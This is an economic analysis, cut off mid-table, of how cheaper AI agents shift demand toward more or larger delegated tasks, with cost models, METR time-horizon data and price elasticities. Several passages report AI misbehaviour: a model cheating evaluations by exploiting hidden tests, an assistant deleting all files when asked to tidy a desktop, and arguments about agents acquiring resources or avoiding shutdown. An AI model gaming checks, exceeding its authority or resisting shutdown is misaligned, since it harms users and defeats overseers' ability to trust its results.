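# More tasks or larger tasks as demand for AI agents grows

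## Number, size and limits of a delegated task

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, until it finishes a job or needs to ask a person something. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the price of this work falls very roughly five to ten times a year for any fixed level of capability. Buyers can then purchase much more work, sometimes so much more that their total spending rises (a Jevons effect). The extra work can take the form of more tasks or larger tasks.

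For example, a small firm might pay an agent $600 a month to fix ten bugs in its booking program. Each fix costs $60 and would take a programmer about an hour. If the price falls to $10 a year later, the ten fixes cost $100, leaving $500 of the old monthly budget. The firm could spend that on fifty more small fixes, or on one rewrite of the whole program that would take a programmer fifty hours, at the same $10 per hour of human-equivalent work.

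A firm that buys fifty hours of an agent's work would pay the same for fifty fixes as for one rewrite. With the fixes, the firm has to write fifty instructions and check fifty results, but it can throw out a bad fix and keep the rest. The rewrite needs only one instruction, after which the agent makes many choices that somebody at the firm would otherwise have made between fixes. Economists call growth in the number of purchases the extensive margin and growth in the size of each purchase the intensive margin.

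### What counts as one task

A delegated task is work that a person or a program hands to an AI system, along with a criterion, even a provisional one, for when it is done. For a bug fix, the criterion might be that a test that used to fail now passes.

Definitions of "agent" vary, but most involve tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It notes that this fits the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how ChatGPT maker OpenAI wants its models to behave, describes such a loop. The model writes a message to a tool, the tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model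 produces a message that hands control back.

Every pass around the loop uses tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Providers charge by the token, so they count tokens most carefully, but they know much less about how many tasks those tokens served.

They can often see turns and sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one human input and the next. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a firm that sells analytics on software teams, defines a turn in nearly the same way and a session as a connected series of turns between one user and one agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred.

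Sessions and turns don't correspond one-to-one with tasks. Someone may fix six unrelated bugs in one session, or spread one rewrite over thirty. A turn can end because the agent finished, the agent had a question or the user interrupted it. Anthropic also can't reliably tell which requests sent to its models by customers' own software belong to the same session. So anyone who wants to know how many tasks people delegate, or how large the tasks are, has to infer it.

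The size of a task is usually measured by how long it takes a person. For most of the test tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests what agents can do, pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. This doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It probably also overstates the time an insider would need, since METR's professionals start each task with no prior context, like a new hire.

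To measure size, we still have to decide where one task stops and the next begins. If the firm pastes fifty bug reports into a single message, that could count as one delegated task or fifty. METR counts work as one task only if it can't trivially be split into independent pieces, so it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Counting each handover as one task would instead make the same problems, sent together, a single thousand-hour task.

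The handover count seems the better one for most questions about demand, because it tracks how much work a person passes on with a single instruction. METR's rule captures the horizon of a task, meaning how far ahead the agent has to plan and act. The horizon of the maths problems stays at an hour however many of them there are. When an agent debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new fault, what it should do in the ninth hour depends on what it tried in the second. (METR's own phrase "time horizon" refers to something else, the human time of the tasks at which a given agent succeeds with a given probability, usually half. That is a measure of the agent's ability.)

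### Four factors behind a rise in token use

Total token use always breaks down in the following way:

$$\text{total tokens} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{human hours}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{human hour}}$$

Total tokens equal the number of users times tasks per user, times human hours per task, times tokens per human hour. This is an identity because the other units cancel to leave tokens, so it holds whatever buyers do. Growth in the number of tasks comes from the first two factors, users and tasks per user. Human hours per task measures task size. Tokens per human hour measures compute per unit of work, which is the amount of text the model processes to do what would take a person an hour.

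Suppose a provider sees its monthly token volume rise twelvefold, with these (invented) figures behind it:

| Factor | Before | After | Multiple | Share of the growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 28% |
| Tasks per user | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 16% |
| Human hours per task | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 28% |
| Tokens per human hour | 200,000 | 400,000 | 2 | 28% |
| Total tokens | 2 billion | 24 billion | 12 | 100% |

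The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply, and any attempt to credit each one with a number of added tokens depends on the order of the steps. If the doubling in task size comes first, it adds 2 billion tokens. If it comes last, when the other three factors have already brought the total to 12 billion, it adds 12 billion. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and order stops mattering:

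$$\ln 12 = \ln 2 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.69 + 0.41 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.48$$

Each doubling accounts for 0.69 of 2.48, or 28%. Growth in number (users and tasks per user together) makes up 44% of the rise, and growth in size makes up 28%. The same twelvefold increase could also come from many other splits, including one in which no task got larger.

The identity needs the arithmetic mean of hours per task, since only that mean, multiplied by the number of tasks, gives total hours. The choice of mean also matters when averaging several people's times on the same task. In a note on the limits of its figures, METR (2026) says that using arithmetic instead of geometric means for this step would raise its task times by about 25%. If an analyst uses one method throughout, the difference does not affect growth rates. If the analyst switches from geometric to arithmetic means between two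 dates, tasks will seem to have grown by about a quarter even if their length has not changed, and compute per unit of work will seem to have fallen by about a fifth.

### More compute on the same task, or a larger task

Tokens per task is the product of the last two factors, so when agents use far more tokens per task, the token count alone doesn't show which factor changed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates the two by comparing the agent's cost with what a human would charge for the same task.

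If a programmer charges $100 an hour and an agent does a job that would take the programmer one hour for $5, the agent costs 5% as much as the programmer. If the agent's typical bill later rises to $50 because the typical job has grown to ten hours of the programmer's time, the programmer would charge $1,000 and the agent would still cost 5% as much. If the bill rises to $50 while the typical job still takes the programmer one hour, the agent costs 50% as much. Greenblatt would reserve the term "inference scaling" (inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it) for this second case, where cost rises as a fraction of human cost.

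Spending per task can grow only so far if the agent's price rises relative to a human's. An agent that costs 50% as much as a programmer is one doubling away from costing the same, and past that point most buyers would have little reason to use it. Growth in task size doesn't have this limit if the agent's price stays a constant fraction of the human's. An agent that moves from ten-hour jobs to hundred-hour jobs at 5% of human cost still saves the buyer 95%.

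Greenblatt illustrates this with a graph of budget against the size of task that a worker can complete half the time. The line for people is straight, because a task twice as large takes twice the wages. The line for an agent also starts straight but then bends, and beyond the bend extra spending adds little to the size of task it can complete. A better model mostly moves the bend further out. The curves use made-up data, and Greenblatt only suspects that progress over 2025 looked like this, with some exceptions.

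The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, reads the evidence less favourably. Ord defines an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of a task at the edge of its ability (where it succeeds half the time) divided by the hours a human would need for the task. Using costs read off a METR chart, Ord finds moderate evidence that this hourly cost is rising from model to model. Token prices are relevant to that trend, but Ord's figures for a single model also show how task size and hourly rate each contribute to the cost of a task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cost about $13 per human-equivalent hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost of one task rose from roughly $10 to $240. Task size grew 2.7-fold and the hourly rate ninefold. Measured in logarithms, size accounts for about 31% of the increase and the rate for 69%.

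Ord warns that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older model. But a uniform error in the price per token would change both hourly figures by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The separate factors in the identity can therefore rise together, because a buyer who pushes an agent close to its limit pays for a larger task and at a higher hourly rate. The firm with the booking program gets its rewrite for $500 only if fifty hours falls on the straight part of the agent's line. For messy work the straight part is probably shorter than tests suggest, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

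Compute per unit of work can also fall. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December to reach the same score. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token of the newer model cost more. Growth in spending therefore can't be inferred from growth in tokens, or the reverse, without the price per token.

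### Why averages mislead

Suppose a group of buyers delegates 100 tasks a month, each of which would take a person an hour. When the price falls, they keep those 100 tasks and add 120 six-minute tasks that nobody would have bothered to delegate before, along with 5 ten-hour tasks.

| Task size | Tasks before | Tasks after | Human hours after | Share of hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 0 | 120 | 12 | 7% |
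| One hour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62% |
| Ten hours | 0 | 5 | 50 | 31% |
| All | 100 | 225 | 162 | 100% |

Most of the added work is in ten-hour tasks, a size nobody delegated before, even though the median task fell from one hour to six minutes and the mean fell from 1 hour to 0.72 hours. Ten-hour tasks account for 50 of the 62 added hours, and they make up 2% of all tasks and 31% of the work. Someone who saw only the median and mean would conclude that cheap AI leads people to delegate smaller tasks. The four-factor identity, calculated with the mean, supports the same conclusion. The number of tasks rose to 2.25 times its earlier level while mean size fell to 0.72 of its earlier level, so growth in number accounts for more than all of the 62% rise in work.

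Even a correctly calculated mean can't show that task sizes have spread in both directions, and a median is worse because it ignores how large the large tasks are. It is more useful to compare the share of work, tokens or spending in each size band at two dates, preferably for the same users. If the users differ, an influx of newcomers with small requests can lower the average even while every established user is delegating more.

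Real usage is at least this lopsided. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes in early January 2026, sixty times as long. A rising mean can also mislead, because a small share of sessions can produce it. Anthropic estimates that the average value of a Claude Code session, judged by what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Every session could have become about 27% more valuable, or 3% of sessions could have become ten times as valuable while the rest stayed the same. Anthropic reports that value rose within many kinds of work, so a shift from lower-value to higher-value kinds can't be the whole explanation, but a small share of sessions could still account for the rise within each kind.

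### Limits and open-endedness

The size of a task is a poor guide to whether it has limits. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that future AI will mostly take the form of services, and that services typically aim to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Adapting this wording, we can define a bounded task as one that limits what the agent should produce, the money, computing power and other resources it may use, and how long it may take.

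Besides a budget and a deadline, an agent's task needs a limit on authority, meaning which actions the agent may take and who may change its instructions. An agent can stay within its budget and deadline and still do something nobody approved. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files. The *Model Spec* also gives no authority by default to text returned by a tool, so a web page the agent reads can't enlarge its task.

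The other addition is a stopping point, a state in which the task is finished. A deadline alone doesn't provide one. If a firm gives an agent $500 every month to improve its search ranking, each month has limits on time and resources, but the task never ends.

Translating 10,000 pages of technical manuals is a large task, but its limits are easier to state than those of an instruction to "keep our server costs low". At a page an hour, the work would take a translator 10,000 hours, or about five years full-time. The agent may read the source files and write to one folder, it has a budget and a delivery date, and it is finished after the last page. The task also has a short horizon, since the agent can treat most pages separately as long as it keeps the terminology consistent. Drexler makes the related point that a good translation system needs very broad knowledge of the world, but its job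 is still only to turn one text into another, however capable it gets.

The instruction about servers is five words long and has none of these limits. It has no end point, because no bill is low enough to complete the task. It doesn't specify whether the agent may lower costs by deleting backups, cancelling a contract or moving customer data to a cheaper country. It also has no definite size, because the human hours keep adding up for as long as the instruction stands. The firm could get much of what it wants from a bounded task, such as switching off the unused machines on a list by Friday, touching nothing else, and reporting the saving.

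An open-ended task can easily look like a small one in usage data. An agent that monitors server costs might check a few numbers every hour, which a log would record as hundreds of tiny jobs. Anthropic asked Claude to rate nearly a million tool calls for how independently the agent was acting, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the highest-rated clusters were ongoing tasks of this sort, such as routine checks of system health (8.0) and watching email to alert operators to urgent messages (7.5). Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. These tasks may each involve little work at a time, so even a good record of task sizes would not show that they are open-ended.

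Safety researchers care about the difference because the limits on a task may affect whether an agent tries to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a wide range of final goals would give a capable agent the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation and acquiring resources, since both help with nearly anything. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. For an agent that has to translate a document by Friday, acquiring more computers or making itself hard to switch off would mostly waste the time and money it has for the document. An agent told to maximise the flow of money into an account can always use more resources and always loses something if it is shut down. By this argument, the translating agent has less reason to misbehave, but it still has some, since a shutdown at page 4,000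 would leave the job unfinished. Drexler also reports a caution from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who pointed out around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A game of chess already has a definite end, so a stopping point wouldn't prevent this, but a limit on resources would, provided it holds.

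## Why a buyer would choose more tasks or larger ones

The firm with the booking program can give an agent the whole fifty-hour rewrite as one task, or split it into smaller tasks and hand them over one at a time. Smaller tasks take more work to specify and check, but they put less work at risk each time the agent fails, so the best size depends on how the extra work compares with the reduced risk. The small model below uses invented figures to illustrate which changes make the best size larger or smaller.

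### A model of the handoff

Suppose the firm cuts the job into tasks that would each take a person T hours. Each attempt costs h dollars for the handoff (the human time spent writing the instruction and checking the result) plus c dollars of compute for each hour the task would take a person. The attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate per human hour. A λ of 0.1 means the agent fails about one attempt in ten at a one-hour task. The firm discovers a failure only when it checks the finished result, and the agent then restarts the task from scratch.

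An attempt that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so each finished task needs e^(λT) attempts. Multiplying by the cost of an attempt and dividing by T gives the cost per finished hour of work:

$$C(T) = \left(\frac{h}{T} + c\right)e^{\lambda T}$$

The first factor falls as tasks get longer, because each handoff covers more work. The second factor rises, because long tasks fail more often. Say a handoff costs $20, which buys twelve minutes of a programmer who charges $100 an hour, compute costs the $10 per human hour that the firm already pays, and λ is 0.1. The rewrite then costs:

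| Task size | Tasks | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attempts in all | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 90% | 55 | $1,658 |
| 3.6 hours | 14 | 70% | 20 | $1,115 |
| 10 hours | 5 | 37% | 14 | $1,631 |
| 50 hours | 1 | 0.7% | 148 | $77,175 |

Setting the derivative of C(T) to zero gives the condition for the cheapest size, and the positive solution follows from the usual formula for quadratics:

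$$\lambda c T^2 + \lambda h T - h = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{h}{2c}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4c}{\lambda h}} - 1\right)$$

With the figures above, T is about 3.6 hours. Changing one figure at a time moves it as follows:

| Change | Best task size | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 hours | 70% | $22.30 |
| Compute falls from $10 to $1 | 7.3 hours | 48% | $7.76 |
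| Failure rate halves to 0.05 | 5.4 hours | 76% | $17.95 |
| Handoff falls from $20 to $2 | 1.3 hours | 88% | $13.14 |

Cheaper compute favours larger tasks because a failed attempt wastes less money, so the firm can try longer tasks and accept more failures. But this effect has a limit. A second tenfold price cut, to 10 cents, raises the best task size only from 7.3 to 9.5 hours, and free compute would raise it only to 1/λ, here 10 hours. Every failure still wastes a handoff, so only a more reliable agent would make tasks longer than that worthwhile.

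Cheaper handoffs lead a firm to buy more tasks rather than larger ones, because it no longer needs to spread the cost of each handoff over many hours of work. The price of compute matters only relative to the price of a handoff. If both fall tenfold, the best task size stays at exactly 3.6 hours and any extra demand goes entirely into more tasks. So we can't tell which kind of growth to expect just from AI work getting cheaper. For instance, when a second agent takes over the specifying and checking, the handoff gets cheaper along with everything else, but it isn't free. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), treats the tokens that agents use to keep each other up to date and settle conflicts as a transaction cost, like the overheads of a company with many departments.

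### Which work becomes worth buying

So far the job has been fixed, but lower costs also bring in work that nobody would have delegated before. Compare a six-minute task with a thirty-hour task that can't be split, when the alternative is the programmer at $100 an hour:

| | Six-minute task | Thirty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $10 | $3,000 |
| Agent, starting figures | $21 | $6,427 |
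| Agent, compute at $1 | $20 | $1,004 |
| Agent, failure rate halved | $21 | $1,434 |
| Agent, handoff at $2 | $3 | $6,066 |

At the starting figures, the agent is the worse choice for both the six-minute task and the thirty-hour one. Cheaper compute or better reliability makes the thirty-hour task worth delegating but does almost nothing for the six-minute task, where nearly the whole cost is the handoff. Cheaper handoffs make the six-minute task worth delegating but do almost nothing for the thirty-hour one. Much of the newly delegated work will be work no one would have paid a programmer to do. For that work, the agent has to cost less than the result is worth to the buyer, which may be far below $100 an hour.

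Cheaper compute could reduce the number of tasks. When c falls from $10 to $1, the best task size roughly doubles, so the firm has to buy about twice as many hours of work to keep the number of tasks level. The cost per finished hour falls only 2.9-fold, because handoffs haven't got cheaper. The number of tasks therefore grows only if the price elasticity of demand is above about 0.7 in absolute terms, measured on the full cost rather than the token price. With an elasticity of 1, the firm buys 2.9 times as many hours, in tasks about twice as large, so the number of tasks rises by 41%. Where elasticities have been measured, they mostly concern token prices, which leave out the cost of handoffs.

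### METR's time horizon

The failure rate is the only figure in the model with a public measurement. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. To estimate it, METR runs an agent several times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve of success against the logarithm of the time humans take, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

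The newest figures come from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the update from the news site The Information, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

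If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the agent fails at a constant rate, that rate λ is ln 2 divided by 40, or about 0.017 per hour. With a $20 handoff and $10 of compute per hour of task, the best task size is just under 10 hours, a quarter of the horizon, and the agent succeeds 84% of the time. If compute is $1 per hour, the best size is 25 hours. A buyer who follows the model would choose tasks much shorter than the horizon even without distrusting the agent, which could explain part of the gap between what agents can do and what users let them do.

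A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. Starting again from a λ of 0.1, a tenfold drop in the failure rate raises the best task size from 3.6 to 13 hours, while a tenfold drop in the price of compute raises it only to 7.3. On these trends, better reliability increases task size more than lower prices do. A buyer can't simply combine the two gains, because Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall five- to tenfold a year is for a fixed level of capability, whereas the horizon trend is based on the newest models, which may not be cheap.

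The horizon itself is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in METR's human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a forty-hour horizon, the best task size could then be anywhere from about 6 to 15 hours. METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how the evaluators counted attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

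Real work may differ much more from the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with the horizons OpenAI and Google found for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. If the forty-hour figure were 33 times too long, the true horizon would be about 1.2 hours and the best task size about 1.1 hours.

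Some failures also have little to do with a task's length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Splitting that kind of work into shorter tasks won't help if each one still needs judgment the agent lacks.

### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

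The formula e^(−λT) comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that it fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Under this formula, the 50% horizon is a half-life measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

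Ord suggests that this is because a task consists of many steps in sequence, failure at any step can fail the whole task, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate at twelve hours was over 20%.

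Ord has since changed position. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* is based on a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second parameter, k, to let the risk change as a task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

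To see what this would mean for the buyer, we can put k into the handoff model, replacing e^(−λT) with e^(−(T/s)^k), where s is a length that sets the scale. Choosing s so that the 50% horizon stays at 6.9 hours, as in the original example, and keeping the $20 handoff gives these best sizes:

| Risk as the task goes on | Compute at $10 | Compute at $1 | Compute free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 4.4 hours | 13 hours | 30 hours |
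| Constant (k = 1) | 3.6 hours | 7.3 hours | 10 hours |
| Rises (k = 2) | 3.5 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.9 hours |

How risk changes over the course of a task barely matters while compute is expensive, because buyers choose tasks too short for the three risk curves to differ much. It matters a great deal as compute gets cheaper and buyers choose longer tasks. If risk falls as a task goes on, cheap compute should lead buyers to choose very large tasks.

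The data probably can't support that conclusion. Ord noted in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, would look in aggregate like a falling risk, because agents fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the kind of success curve METR fits can never rule out a risk that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured.

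Zhao gets further by using repeated runs. If a task of length T has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is e^(−λT) times e^(−λT), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, whether the tasks are easy or hard. So if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, the curve for two successes should match the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. A smaller shift means that risk rises with length. In METR's public data, no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older release, the interval lay entirely on the side of rising risk. In the newer release, the same was true for nine out of ten in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times.

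These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that separate runs of a given task are independent. METR also never ran the same task at several lengths, so the apparent rise could mean that errors compound, or only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. A constant rate still looks like a defensible middle case.

Splitting tasks to gain reliability is harder to justify when the tasks are already very short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Cutting a half-hour task into fifteen two-minute ones would multiply the handoffs by fifteen and may gain almost no reliability.

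The mix of easy and hard tasks also undermines the model's assumption about retries. METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Suppose the mixed third succeed half the time. A first attempt at a random task then succeeds half the time, but a second attempt after a failure succeeds only one time in six, because the agent can't do most of the tasks it failed. A sensible buyer gives up after a try or two and passes the task to a person. That favours smaller tasks, because when a small piece fails, the buyer can see which part the person needs to take over.

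### Partial credit and the cost of checking

In the model a failed attempt is worth nothing. If the agent instead stopped the moment it went wrong, saving the rest of the compute, the best size would rise from 3.6 hours to 4.9. Being able to resume from saved work changes the answer far more. Suppose automatic tests confirm the work after every human hour, and a failure sends the agent back only to the last confirmed point, with nobody involved. The cost per finished hour becomes:

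$$\frac{h}{T} + c\,e^{\lambda}$$

Here λ is multiplied by the one hour between tests, so the penalty for longer tasks disappears, and the buyer should assign the whole rewrite as one task. Doing so costs about $573, roughly half as much as the best division into separate tasks.

This only works if the tests check what the firm cares about. METR found that in one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code detailing the expected answer. An agent that behaves this way can pass every hourly test without doing the work, so a person still has to read the result.

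Larger tasks take longer to review. Suppose that, besides the fixed $20, the firm spends six minutes of review, or $10, on every human hour of agent work. In the equation, this has the same effect as a higher price of compute. Lowering the price of compute from $10 to $1 then reduces the combined rate only from $20 to $11, and the best size rises from 2.7 to 3.5 hours instead of doubling. Even with free compute, it would be only 3.6 hours. If review cost grows faster than task size, perhaps because every part of a program can interact with every other part, the best size is limited even for a perfect agent. With a review cost of T² dollars and no other cost except the $20 handoff, the best size is √20, or about 4.5 hours.

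Larger tasks can also involve more handoffs with other people. As METR points out, most months-long work that people do requires collaboration, so the cost of specifying and checking such work probably doesn't stay fixed at $20.

A shortage of reviewers, by contrast, favors larger tasks. At twelve minutes each, one programmer can manage forty handoffs in an eight-hour day. Beyond that, each additional handoff takes time from something else, so the firm has a reason to put more work into each one. How much more depends on whether the programmer's time goes to the fixed part of each handoff or to the part that grows with the amount of work.

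### Unbroken chains of steps

In the handoff model, the firm can divide a job anywhere, but most jobs contain some steps that only a person can do, and an agent's task has to end when it reaches one of them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding by Demirer and co-authors that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out contiguous chains of activities. The handoff model gives a reason to expect this.

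Take a job of twelve one-hour steps, of which the agent can do eight. In one version the eight come in a row. In the other, a step for a person follows every second agent step, so the firm can't hand over more than two hours at a time. The agent's part of the job then costs:

| | Eight steps in a row | Four runs of two steps | Extra cost of the breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at $10 | $179 (as two tasks) | $195 | 9% |
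| Compute at $1 | $62 (as one task) | $107 | 72% |

The breaks hardly matter at the higher price, because the firm would have cut the chain in half anyway. At the lower price, the firm wants to hand over all eight hours of work as one task, but the breaks prevent it. The order of the steps therefore matters more as compute gets cheaper, and two firms with the same agent and the same amount of suitable work can end up with tasks of very different sizes.

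Automating one step in the middle can also save more than that step used to cost. With compute at $1, two two-hour runs cost $54 in total, plus $100 for the programmer's hour between them. If the agent learns to do the middle step as reliably as the others, the firm can hand over a single five-hour task for $41. The firm saves the programmer's $100 and another $13 on the agent, even though the agent works an extra hour. Task size rises from two hours to five without any change in the price of compute or the agent's failure rate per hour.

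Johnston and colleagues also report a finding by Demirer and co-authors that large gains on individual tasks may lead to only modest gains in final output, because people later in the process remain a bottleneck. A firm whose agent writes code ten times faster still has to wait for someone to approve the release. Until approval gets faster, a lower price for coding gives the firm little reason to buy more coding tasks or larger ones.

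## What prices and token volumes show

When AI work gets cheaper, buyers nearly always use more of it, but they spend more only if the quantity grows by a larger factor than the price falls. The firm with the booking program used to spend $600 a month on ten hours of agent work at $60 an hour, and the price then fell to $10 an hour. If the firm now buys thirty hours a month, it spends $300, half as much as before. Its spending rises only if it buys more than sixty hours.

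A rise in spending of this kind is a Jevons effect. In the nineteenth century William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so more widely used, and *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, discusses the same argument for AI. The condition for it follows from the fact that spending S is price p times quantity Q:

$$S = pQ \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\ln S}{d\ln p} = 1 - |\varepsilon|$$

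Here ε is the price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one percent change in price. If its absolute value is above 1, the right-hand side is negative and a lower price means higher spending. With a constant elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold price cut multiplies the quantity by 5 and halves spending. With an elasticity of 1.42, it multiplies the quantity by 26 and spending by 2.6. (The figure of 1.42 comes from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), which simulates a halving of the price, so it reflects the assumptions of a model and not the behaviour of buyers.)

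The same threshold applies to computing power. If tokens get cheaper because each one takes less computing, total computing rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1. The number of tokens rises at any elasticity above zero, so growing token counts alone aren't evidence of a Jevons effect.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. They used the OpenRouter data to estimate price elasticity. Better models cost more and also attract more use, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this bias, they compared companies that sell the same open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. Prices for the same open model vary a lot between sellers,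 whereas sellers of the same closed model charge nearly identical prices.

The regression relates the logarithm of the tokens a provider served of a given model on a given day to the logarithm of its price. It also controls for the provider's speed, its delay before responding and the length of text it accepts. The estimate depends heavily on what else the regression holds constant:

| Also held constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
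|---|---|---|
| The day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| The day and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model's popularity on each day, and each provider's usual share of each model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate roughly doubles when the regression compares similar cases. But the last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to −1.5, so it's unclear whether even this elasticity exceeds 1 in absolute value. Some of the response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when it picks a provider for users who haven't chosen one.

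The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, because a provider that cuts its price takes customers from other providers. Suppose ten providers each sell 100 tokens of a model, and one of them cuts its price by 10% and sells 111. If ten of the eleven extra tokens came from its rivals, total use rose by only one token. If all ten providers made the same cut, none would take customers from the others, and total use would rise by about 1%, an elasticity of about 0.1. These figures are invented, but they show how an elasticity of 1.11 between providers is compatible with a market elasticity far below 1.

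Demirer and colleagues therefore read their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They still allow for one in the long run, because firms take time to decide whether and how much to use AI. A price change that has little effect within days could have a large one after a year, once a firm has built a product around the cheaper model. This economic reasoning seems right to me, though we can't determine the size of the long-run effect from daily price differences.

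*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower estimate, also from OpenRouter data. Across models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison doesn't adjust for quality, so it has the same problem as the first row of the table, but worse.

### The price cuts of July 2026

A large price cut in the summer of 2026 produced a much stronger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers a 50% discount on two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, bringing the total discounts to 90% and 60%. A third model, Sol, stayed at full price.

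| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
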